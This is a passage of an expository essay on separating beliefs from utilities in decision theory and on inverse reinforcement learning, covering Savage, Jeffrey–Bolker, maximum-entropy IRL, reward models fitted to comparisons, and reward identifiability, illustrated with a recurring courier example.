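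Savage's other example is a woman who can buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet for a picnic, but doesn't know whether there will be water nearby. He rejected "owning a bathing suit" as a consequence because its value depends on where the picnic is, and suggested consequences like a refreshing swim with friends. But then his theory requires an act that gives her a refreshing swim even at a picnic with no water. Describing consequences in enough detail that their value doesn't depend on the state makes some of them impossible in some states.

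Gaifman and Liu derive utilities from only two constant acts, one better than the other. For the cook, these could be getting a box of chocolates and getting nothing. Bets on the chocolates give us his probabilities, as in Savage's proof. For any act he ranks between the two, there is an event for which he is indifferent between the act and a bet that wins him the chocolates if the event happens. The probability of that event is the act's utility. Suppose his probability for a good egg is 0.8, and he is indifferent between "a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, nothing if it is rotten" and a 60 per cent chance of the chocolates. The omelette then has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when the egg is good, and we can work this out without asking him to imagine making it with a rotten egg.

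With this method, the theory covers fewer acts, mainly those with finitely many consequences. The method also doesn't separate beliefs from utilities, because it still assumes that chocolates are worth the same to the cook whether the egg is good or rotten.

### Dollars, yen and small worlds

Money is not a good choice for the two constant acts, even though we can pay it in any state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example of two currencies. In a simplified version, a trader thinks that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen (a strong yen) or 200 yen (a weak yen). The sums are small, so we can assume that twice the money is worth twice as much to her. She is indifferent between getting $1 if the yen is strong and getting $1 if it is weak. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her probability for a strong yen is 1/2.

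Now we offer her bets in yen. If the yen is strong, ¥100 is worth $1, and if it is weak, ¥200 is worth $1. So she is indifferent between getting ¥100 if the yen is strong and ¥200 if it is weak. If a yen is worth the same to her in both states, her probability for a strong yen is 2/3. Her choices satisfy Savage's postulates in either currency, and they are the same choices, because she can exchange one currency for the other. Her actual degree of belief might be neither 1/2 nor 2/3 but 0.6, in which case a dollar is worth more to her when the yen is weak and a yen is worth more to her when the yen is strong.

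In *When No Price Is Right* (2022), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues allow utility to depend on the state. They consider this particularly important in finance, where exchange rates and relative prices can differ between states.

Savage noticed a similar problem himself. We analyse a "small world", a simplified model whose consequences are really uncertain prospects in the "grand world", which includes everything that matters to the person. A dollar is such a prospect, because what it will buy depends on prices. Savage saw that preferences in a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give different probabilities from those in the grand world. He thought this was unlikely to mislead anyone, but admitted that he had no practical test for it. The trader's dollar bets and yen bets are two small worlds that give different probabilities, so at least one of them must be misleading.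 Choices in the grand world would not provide a test either, because we can multiply and divide there in the same way.

### What the choices still fix

This problem affects utility less than probability. Baccelli points out that the multiplication changes neither the order of consequences nor the order of utility differences within a state, at least in states that affect the agent's choices. For both couriers, L is 80 per cent of the way from M to E in utility. For the doubtful courier, this holds both when the motorway is open (1.44 out of 1.8) and when it is closed (0.16 out of 0.2). Choices between acts therefore determine the 0.8, but not the confident courier's probability of 0.9 that the motorway is open.

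We can't tell from an agent's choices how a step in utility in one state compares with a step in another. Baccelli compares this with adding up the utilities of different people, where each person's scale has its own unit. When a state makes no difference to the agent's choices, we can't even tell whether he considers it possible, since he may not care what he gets in it.

Either description will do if we only want to predict the courier's bets. Karni and Schmeidler note that if we update both sets of probabilities by Bayes's rule when he learns something, they still differ but lead to the same preferences. But if his manager wants to use his opinion to decide where to send another van, she needs to know whether he thinks the motorway is very likely to be open or gives it even odds. It is similarly hard to separate his beliefs from his rewards when an algorithm observes only his behaviour.

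### Other evidence, and its cost

In 1983 Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using hypothetical choices. We could ask the courier which road he would take if he believed that the motorway had a particular chance of being open. The confident courier would take the motorway if the chance was above 80 per cent, and the doubtful courier would take it if the chance was above about 31 per cent, the value of p at which 1.8p equals 1.44p + 0.16(1 − p). We could therefore tell from his answer which description is right. But he can't act on beliefs he doesn't have, so we would have to take his word for it, and if we are willing to do that, we could just ask him how likely he thinks the motorway is to be open. According to Baccelli, Robert Nau accepts this conclusion and treats belief as a basic notion that we learn about from what people tell us. An economist who turned to choices because she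 distrusted such reports would have to give up her original aim to agree with him.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, relies on choices but uses more kinds of them than Savage does. He considers people who can influence what happens to them and who may get information before they choose. For example, someone gets the result of a cholesterol test, then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. Karni looks for policies that pay just enough in bad health to make her as well off as in good health. With such a policy, she has no stake in whether she falls ill, so the test result doesn't change how much trouble she is willing to take over her diet. This lets us recognise the policy from her choices. If we find two such policies and one is better than the other, the difference between them is worth the same to her in sickness and in health, so we can use it to compare her utility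 in the two states.

Suppose the courier has already taken the back road, so he will arrive late whatever happens, and somebody offers to get the motorway opened for a small fee. The confident courier won't pay, because L is worth 0.8 to him either way. The doubtful courier may well pay, because L is worth 1.44 to him if the motorway is open and 0.16 if it is closed.

This approach works only when people can influence the event, so we can't use it for their beliefs about tomorrow's weather. The economist Jacques Drèze, who pioneered it in 1961, accepted the odd conclusion that we can define someone's probability precisely only if they choose it. Baccelli shows that influence isn't always necessary, because we can learn more from some people who violate Savage's postulates. One example is the courier who dislikes unknown odds. His bets on "open" suggested that its probability was 0.7, while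 his bets on "closed" suggested that it was 0.9. According to a theory called maxmin expected utility, his probability for "open" ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, and he values each act by the probability in that range that gives it the lowest expected utility.

Suppose we try to multiply his utilities by a when the motorway is open and by b when it is closed. We then have to divide his probabilities by the same numbers, and they must still add up to 1 at both ends of the range:

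0.7/a + 0.3/b = 1 and 0.9/a + 0.1/b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so we can't change his utilities in this way. For the confident courier, we have only the second equation, and a = 1.8 and b = 0.2 also satisfy it.

The argument assumes that a and b are the same for every act, which we can't check from the courier's choices. Baccelli adds that a range obtained from choices may reflect his dislike of uncertainty as well as his beliefs. We would then have a unique set of probabilities without knowing how much of it reflected his beliefs.

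### Accepting the convention

We could also treat state-independent utility as a convention. Karni argues that Savage's unique probabilities depend on such a convention, and that no choice could refute it. For some purposes, a convention is enough. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that anyone who dislikes risk will invest something in a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. Expected returns depend on probabilities, which Karni and Schmeidler define by a different convention. They scale the utility in each state so that, at the investor's present wealth, an extra dollar adds the same utility in every state. Arrow's result then holds for investors with state-dependent utilities too.

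These probabilities need not be the investor's beliefs, and they can change when she becomes richer. In Aumann's example, if an extra dollar is worth three times as much to the man when his wife is alive, the convention gives her a 75 per cent chance of survival. A bookmaker could use this number to predict which small bets the man will accept, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as the man's own estimate of her chances.

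*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the view that beliefs are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. On this view, multiplying all the courier's probabilities by ten only changes the units, like converting a length from centimetres to millimetres. But the confident and doubtful couriers have different beliefs and desires that lead to the same preferences. A change of units can't turn one into the other, because it would have to change the utility 0.8 into both 1.44 and 0.16, depending on the state. If this is right, state-independent utility is a hypothesis about the courier that may be false, and it is hard to find evidence for it beyond his choices between acts.

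### Utilities for propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided constant acts altogether in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with the help of a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. "I arrive late and the motorway is open" and "I arrive late and the motorway is closed" are different propositions, so they can have different values, and nobody has to compare impossible acts. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y can't both be true, then

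V(X or Y) = [P(X) × V(X) + P(Y) × V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

But the ranking narrows down the probabilities and values less than in Savage's theory. If the courier gives "open" and "closed" a probability of 1/2 each, with a value of 1 for "open" and −1 for "closed", then "open or closed", which is certain to be true, has a value of 0. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + V/2, where V is its value, and divide its value by the same number. "Open" then gets a probability of 3/4 and a value of 2/3, and "closed" gets a probability of 1/4 and a value of −2. "Open or closed" still has a value of 0. As long as no proposition originally had a value of −2 or less, the new numbers satisfy the formula and rank all propositions as before.

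In this theory, choices don't even fix the ratios of differences in value. The step from "closed" to "open or closed" was as large as the step from "open or closed" to "open", and it is now three times as large. The probabilities are unique only if there is no limit to how good a proposition can be and no limit to how bad. The philosopher James Joyce proposed starting from the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, as well as her preferences. With suitable axioms this makes the probabilities unique, but only because we no longer derive her beliefs from her preferences alone.

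## How inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to behaviour

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey all start from a ranking of options, most of which the courier will never be offered. Someone who only watches him drive has no such ranking, only a record of the roads he took. She has to add a model of the environment, such as how often the motorway is open after each radio bulletin, and a behaviour model. She then looks for a reward that would have produced the record. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates this method to revealed preference, but points out that work on preferences usually deals with single choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, each choice may affect which choices come next.

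The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The analyst has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what it could sense, plus a model of its environment. From these, the analyst has to determine the reward the agent is optimising. One of Russell's reasons was that researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, but nobody can see an animal's reward. Not knowing the reward matters most when an agent weighs several things at once. The courier may care about punctuality, fuel and the strain of merging into heavy traffic, and we can't know in advance how much weight he gives to each.

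His other, practical reason was that it is often easier to show a machine how to do a task than to write down a reward for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows the right reward function. Copying the demonstrator's behaviour without learning the reward is of little use when circumstances change. If roadworks close the back road, a driverless van can't work out from the courier's habits whether to try the motorway or wait. It can work this out from the courier's reward and a new model of the roads.

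### The inequalities that make a policy optimal

Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, P the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and γ the discount rate. A state's value is the expected return from there onwards, which equals its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If V is the list of these values, then V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

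The observed policy is optimal if and only if the agent can't gain by switching to another action in any state. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so only the value of the next state matters. Let Pₐ be the transition probabilities when the agent takes action a. As Oh derives in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the condition is that PV ≥ PₐV for every action a and in every state, or

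(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear in R, so standard software for linear programming can find rewards that satisfy them.

Take the courier who always uses the back road, although the motorway is open on 95 mornings in 100. Whatever happens, he is back at the depot the next day, so the future cancels out and we get

R(L) ≥ 0.95 R(E) + 0.05 R(M).

With R(E) = 1 and R(M) = 0, this inequality gives the lower limit of 0.95 we found for him earlier. But the analyst doesn't know that he likes arriving early best and missing the delivery least. A reward of 0 for everything also satisfies the inequality, because every policy is optimal for someone who doesn't care what happens.

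Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing one solution. They favoured rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards. For each state s, let G(s) be the smallest value that the left side of the inequalities takes there for any alternative action. The algorithm maximises

Σ G(s) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over all states and every reward has to lie between −Rmax and Rmax. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes this criterion too. The coefficient λ controls how many rewards end up at 0.

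For the courier, let Rmax = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that changing a reward from 0 to 1 or −1 incurs a penalty of 0.5. Raising R(L) to 1 widens the gap by 1, and lowering R(E) to −1 widens it by 0.95, so both changes are worth making. Lowering R(M) to −1 would widen it by only 0.05. The algorithm therefore returns 1 for L, −1 for E and 0 for M. This reward explains every choice the courier made, but it implies that he would rather miss the delivery than arrive early. Ng and Russell offered the criterion as a heuristic, and nothing in the courier's behaviour supports it.

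For some purposes a wrong reward does no harm. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the numbers of early, late and missed deliveries. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals, so a van whose totals match the courier's will earn the same expected return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng used this fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) to build an algorithm that performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. But the guarantee applies only to the environment in which they observed the expert, so we can't use it to predict how the courier would choose if the odds on the motorway changed.

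### Probabilities for rewards

Real drivers don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If the courier sometimes takes the motorway and sometimes the back road after the same bulletin, the inequalities hold only if he is exactly indifferent. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that he always picks the better road. They used what we can call the Boltzmann choice rule:

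probability of action a in state s = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally from then on. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to never making a mistake.

The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards. She multiplies each reward's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the observed actions given that reward. She then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, her new probability for each reward.

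Suppose she fixes E at 1 and M at 0, sets β to 10, and thinks that L is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.8. The motorway has a 70 per cent chance of being open, and the courier takes the back road. If L is worth 0.8, the back road is better by 0.1 and he takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If L is worth 0.5, the back road is worse by 0.2 and he takes it with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. Seeing his choice raises her probability that L is worth 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. A second morning like this one raises it to 0.97.

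Ramachandran and Amir showed that the best policy under such a posterior is the one that is optimal for the average reward, because the expected return of any policy is linear in the rewards. After the first morning, L has an average reward of 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.76, so a van working for the courier should take the motorway when its chance of being open is above 76 per cent.

They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at 0. Penalising large rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that most states have rewards near 0, which is reasonable for a maze with one prize but less so for deliveries.

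In simulated environments with between 10 and 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method estimated the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. One simulated agent hadn't finished learning, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither fitted the behaviour model exactly. Ramachandran and Amir could measure the error because they had generated the rewards themselves. A human driver's true reward is unknown, so an estimate of it can't be checked in this way.

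### Matching averages over whole routes

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole routes. They described each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of turns, and took the route's reward to be the weighted sum θ·f(ζ). They then required the model's average features to match the drivers'.

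Many distributions over routes can meet this requirement. Suppose there are three routes, with no hard left turns, one and two, and a driver averages half a hard left per trip. He could be splitting his trips evenly between the first two routes, or taking the first on three trips in four and the third on the rest. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which is the most evenly spread of those that match the averages. They wanted to avoid attributing any preference to the driver that the averages didn't require. When the outcome of each turn is certain, the distribution has the form

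P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to routes, with β absorbed into the weights.

The algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's averages with the driver's. If hard lefts start with a weight of 0, the three routes are equally likely and the model averages one hard left per trip. The driver averages 0.5, so the algorithm lowers the weight. It stops at about −0.83, where the routes have probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 and the model also averages 0.5. Matching the averages also gives the maximum-likelihood weight, the one that makes the observed trips most probable.

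Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours across 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described their type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns between them. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or circular, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

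| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the distance driven, though Rawat and Rust summarise this as nearly 80 per cent of paths. It predicted only about half of the trips almost completely. Taxi drivers mostly want to arrive quickly, and assuming they wanted nothing else would have lowered the share of distance predicted by only 6.4 percentage points.

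The maximum margin method, by Nathan Ratliff and colleagues, looks for weights that give the observed route a higher score than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. It works poorly when the driver makes mistakes or cares about something missing from the features, because there may then be no weights that put his route ahead by the required margin. The junction method can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin with the same road. A driver who chooses evenly at each junction takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

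The 2008 method works less well when an action's result depends on chance. Its approximation weights each possible outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward, so it predicts choices as if the courier were fond of risk. Suppose the rewards are 10 for E, 8 for L and 0 for M, and the motorway has an even chance of being open. The motorway's weight is 0.5e¹⁰ + 0.5e⁰, about 11,014, and the back road's is e⁸, about 2,981. The model gives the courier a 79 per cent chance of taking the motorway, although its expected reward is 5 and the back road's is 8.

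In 2010, Ziebart and others corrected this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, which they called causal entropy. The action probabilities now depend on expected values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

probability of a in s = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)).

The first sum runs over possible next states s′, and the others over actions. With β = 1 and the same rewards, the courier takes the motorway less than 5 per cent of the time. Unlike Ramachandran and Amir's Q*, this Q accounts for the agent also choosing imperfectly later on. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this method as the most popular formulation of the problem. The analyst still has to choose the features. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software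 library, implies that if the courier avoids the motorway because he hates tunnels, and she hasn't recorded tunnels, the method can't recover that part of his reward.

### Bus engines and private reasons

Economists reached the same equations more than a decade before Russell posed his problem. In 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided which buses needed a new engine. A replacement is expensive, but an old engine costs more to run and may break down. From mileage records and replacement dates, Rust estimated how Zurcher weighed these costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still uses engine replacement as a running example.

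Zurcher sometimes replaced one engine and kept another with the same mileage. Rust didn't treat this as a mistake. He assumed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that weren't in the records, such as a worrying noise, and added a private term ε(a) to the reward for each action. Zurcher always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), but to an observer who can't see ε his choices look random. If the private terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of each action is

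exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where σ measures how widely the private terms vary. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ, and Q satisfies the same equations as in the causal entropy method. Economists call models of this type dynamic discrete choice.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the two traditions, which reach the same choice rule. Economists integrate out a private shock, while computer scientists add an entropy bonus to the agent's return. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because they see no reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policies. Both accounts make the same predictions about the courier, but they explain his choices differently. If he takes the motorway on a morning when the back road looks better, he has either made a mistake or had a reason that the analyst couldn't see. Someone who wants to help him should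 correct the choice if it was a mistake and respect it if he had a reason.

Both groups also fit their models in a similar way. An outer loop tries a reward, an inner loop computes the behaviour it would produce, and the outer loop adjusts the reward to improve the fit. Russell knew of the economists' work, and *Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites papers by Rust and Thomas Sargent. Computer scientists more often want the reward so that they can make a machine behave well, whereas economists usually want to predict what people will do under policies that nobody has tried. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, for example, estimated what Danish car owners want and used the result to simulate a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol. They concluded that this would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

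### Larger models and missing road maps

The inner loop takes a lot of computation, and much recent work tries to speed it up or avoid it. Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) made estimation up to a thousand times faster by reformulating the equations. Other methods don't use an explicit model of the environment. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) train one neural network to estimate Q(s, a) and another to estimate the expected value of the next state. They subtract γ times the second estimate from the first to get the reward. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) also use the recorded transitions directly, without first estimating the transition probabilities.

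These methods don't require the analyst to write down the odds on the motorway, but they still assume that the courier's expectations match the records. They would therefore also overestimate L for the courier who remembered last year's roadworks.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and reported that the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent. In a 2026 study, Lee, Sudhir and Wang applied a related method to people reading serial fiction online, using the text of each chapter as part of the state. A reader's decision to pay for another episode depends partly on what she expects from later ones. Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up at 0 and measured the other rewards relative to that. Their simulations suggest that publishers would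 earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

Neural networks fit behaviour well, but their parameters don't have a plain meaning, such as how much a driver dislikes left turns. Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore fit a simpler choice model to the predictions of a network trained on travel data. A person can read the simpler model's preference weights, but these weights describe the network, so they are only as accurate about the travellers as the network is.

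### Rewards from comparisons

Developers of chatbots often fit a reward to judgements instead of actions. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A neural network, the reward model, gives each answer a score r, and the developers assume that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β set to 1. The developers adjust the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues had used the same approach in 2017 with short clips of simulated robots and video games, where the score of a clip was the sum of the rewards for its steps.

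Fitting the scores doesn't require a model of the environment, because people compare finished results. A courier who compares a late delivery with a missed one doesn't need to estimate the chance that the motorway is open. For the same reason, his comparisons contain no information about the risks he would accept.

### Where the sizes of the numbers come from

Suppose the courier sometimes knows exactly how each road will turn out. When he can choose between arriving early and arriving late, he picks early 95 per cent of the time. When he can choose between arriving late and missing the delivery, he picks late 95 per cent of the time. According to the Boltzmann rule, the odds of 95 to 5 depend on the difference in utility:

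β [u(E) − u(L)] = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

β [u(L) − u(M)] = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

The two steps are equal, so if E is 1 and M is 0, the fit gives an L of 0.5 and a β of about 5.9. But his answers about gambles still put L at 0.8.

Now he has a choice between L for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of E and a 30 per cent chance of M. The fitted model assigns a value of 0.7 to the gamble and 0.5 to L, so it predicts that he will take the gamble 76 per cent of the time. He says he would turn it down, because he wants at least an 80 per cent chance of E. The model is wrong about which option he prefers whenever the chance of E is between 50 and 80 per cent.

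The utility of 0.8 and the Boltzmann rule can't both be right about him, unless β changes from one choice to the other. If L is at 0.8, the step from M to L is four times as large as the step from L to E. He picks E over L with odds of 19 to 1, so with the same β he should pick L over M with odds of 19⁴ to 1, or 130,321 to 1. He would then choose a missed delivery about once in 130,000 choices, but he actually does so once in 20.

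His errors may have nothing to do with the stakes. If he misreads the delivery sheet one time in 20, he would pick the better option 95 per cent of the time in both comparisons, however bad a missed delivery was. We would then infer a utility of 0.5 for L even if M meant losing his job. We can test this by letting him choose between E and M. Under the Boltzmann rule the odds multiply, so he should pick E with odds of 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 99.7 per cent of the time. If he still picks it only 95 per cent of the time, no utilities fit all three comparisons under that rule.

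If he passes the test, the rule describes his choices between guaranteed results, and 0.5 is the right number for predicting them. It may also match how strongly he says he prefers one result to another. But he can pass the test and still turn down the 70 per cent gamble, so we can't assume the number also describes his attitude to risk.

On the economist's reading, the 5 per cent are mornings when he has a private reason to arrive late. The fitted difference between E and L then measures how much he usually prefers E, relative to how much his private reasons vary. If those reasons vary more in one comparison than in the other, the fitted difference in that comparison will be too small.

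If the courier never erred, always picking E over L and L over M, his choices would not determine the sizes of the differences in reward. The analyst could always improve the fit by making both differences larger, and any value of L between 0 and 1 would be consistent with his choices. She would get a particular number only from her prior, a penalty, or the point at which she stopped the algorithm.

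The sizes can come from gambles if the record contains them. Suppose the radio announces the motorway's chance of being open, and the courier believes it. He takes the motorway less than half the time when that chance is below 80 per cent and more than half the time when it is above. The Boltzmann rule predicts an even split when the two roads have the same expected utility, whatever β is, so the fit puts L at 0.8. His errors make the switch between roads gradual but don't change the chance at which he is equally likely to take either. Observing his choices therefore gives the analyst, in effect, the result of a standard gamble.

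The taxi weights come from an intermediate case. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds of motorway driving and found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment. With everything else equal, drivers in the model are therefore as likely to accept ten more segments as 14 more seconds on the motorway. This exchange rate doesn't depend on how often drivers err, but it does depend on the assumption that ten segments are ten times as bad as one.

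Developers usually fit reward models for chatbots without stated odds or such a rate of exchange. If 95 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the scores differ by 2.94, whether those people think A is slightly better or much better. A trivial improvement that everybody notices can therefore produce a larger difference in score than a serious one that many people miss. Yet developers train the chatbot to maximise its expected score, which treats the scores as utilities for gambles. Suppose the chatbot can give a plain answer or try for an excellent one that turns out useless three times in ten. If the scores for useless, plain and excellent answers have the same spacing as the courier's 0, 0.5 and 1, training will favour the attempt, even if everyone who made the comparisons would have chosen the plain answer at those odds.

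## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

Suppose an analyst has watched the courier long enough to know exactly how often he takes each road after each radio bulletin. Many different rewards will still fit what she knows, and watching him for more mornings won't help her choose between them. Some of the differences between these rewards have no effect on his choices, but others would lead him to take a different road if the odds changed. If she is wrong about what he believes, or about how he makes mistakes, the reward that fits best may not be his.

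### Moving reward along the route

A drive has two steps, from the depot to a junction and from the junction to the client. The first step has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Now we give each place a number called its potential, which is 5 for the junction and 0 for the depot and the client. We change the reward for each step by adding the discounted potential of the place he reaches and subtracting the potential of the place he leaves. The step to the junction then has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the step to the client has a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before.

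Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 under the name potential shaping. In general,

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential, which has to be 0 in any state where the process ends. Whatever a state adds to the return when the agent arrives, it takes away again when he leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains. All histories that start at the depot change by the same amount, and he ranks them as before. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. If the process never ends and the discount rate is 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each step.

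Programmers use potential shaping to reward a learning program for partial progress without changing which policy is best. But it also means the analyst can't tell what the courier thinks of a single step from its reward. Rewards of 4.5 and −4 fit his driving exactly as well as 0 and 1, even though they suggest that he loves junctions and hates handing over parcels.

### Moving reward between outcomes

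*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes another change to the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal, called S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It raises the reward for one possible next state after an action and lowers it for another, so that the action's average reward stays the same.

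Suppose everybody knows that the motorway is open on 90 per cent of mornings. The table gives two reward functions for arriving early (E), arriving late (L) and missing the delivery (M).

| | Ordinary reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early (E) | 1 | 0 |
| Late (L), by the back road | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Missed (M) | 0 | 9 |
| Average for the motorway, open 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average for the motorway, open 20% of the time | 0.2 | 7.2 |
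| Better road when the motorway is open 20% of the time | back road | motorway |

At the usual odds, both rewards give the motorway an average of 0.9. The courier's choices depend only on these averages, even if he makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann rule, so we could not tell the two rewards apart however many mornings we watched him. But if flooding cuts the motorway's chance of being open to 20 per cent, a driverless van given the redistributed reward will head for the motorway, because that reward is higher when the delivery is missed.

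Knowing whether the courier would rather arrive early or miss the delivery would settle the matter, but neither road offers him that choice. The analyst may reply that no courier wants to miss deliveries. She is surely right, but she knows this from her experience with couriers, not from observing his driving.

### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds, on the assumption that the behaviour model is correct. They start with an optimal policy that takes every best action some of the time. It determines the reward up to an optimality-preserving transformation, which is any change that leaves the same actions best in every state. Formally, a new reward R′ is possible if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a, the expected value of

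R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)

is at most Ψ(s), and equals Ψ(s) exactly when a was a best action under the old reward. Here S′ is the next state, and Ψ gives the value of each state under R′.

Noisy behaviour contains more information about the reward, because how often the courier takes the worse road depends on how much worse it is. If he follows the Boltzmann rule or the maximum causal entropy model, and the analyst knows β, potential shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward she can't detect.

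She could also ask him to choose between lotteries over whole histories, such as a week of late arrivals or a coin toss between a week of early arrivals and a week of missed deliveries. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, these choices determine the return up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues show that the analyst therefore can't detect a change in the reward's unit, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, or changes to the rewards for steps that can never happen.

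| What the analyst observes | Changes to the reward that she can't detect | What she learns about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any that keep the same actions best | 0.9 R(E) + 0.1 R(M) > R(L) |
| A noisy policy, with β known | Potential shaping, redistribution | 0.9 R(E) + 0.1 R(M) − R(L) = 0.1 |
| Choices between lotteries over histories | Change of unit, potential shaping with equal potentials at the start, changes to impossible steps | L is 80 per cent of the way from M to E |

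Lotteries rule out the redistributed reward, because the courier can now choose between E and M. But they don't distinguish rewards of 4.5 and −4 on the way to the client from rewards of 0 and 1, because each drive from the depot has the same return under both. His choices between lotteries show how he values whole histories, but we can still divide that value between the steps in different ways.

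The noisy policy and the lotteries each reveal something about the reward that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that two such sources together always narrow down the reward further than either alone. For the courier, the lotteries show that L is 0.8, and the noisy choices add the size of the unit relative to his tendency to make mistakes.

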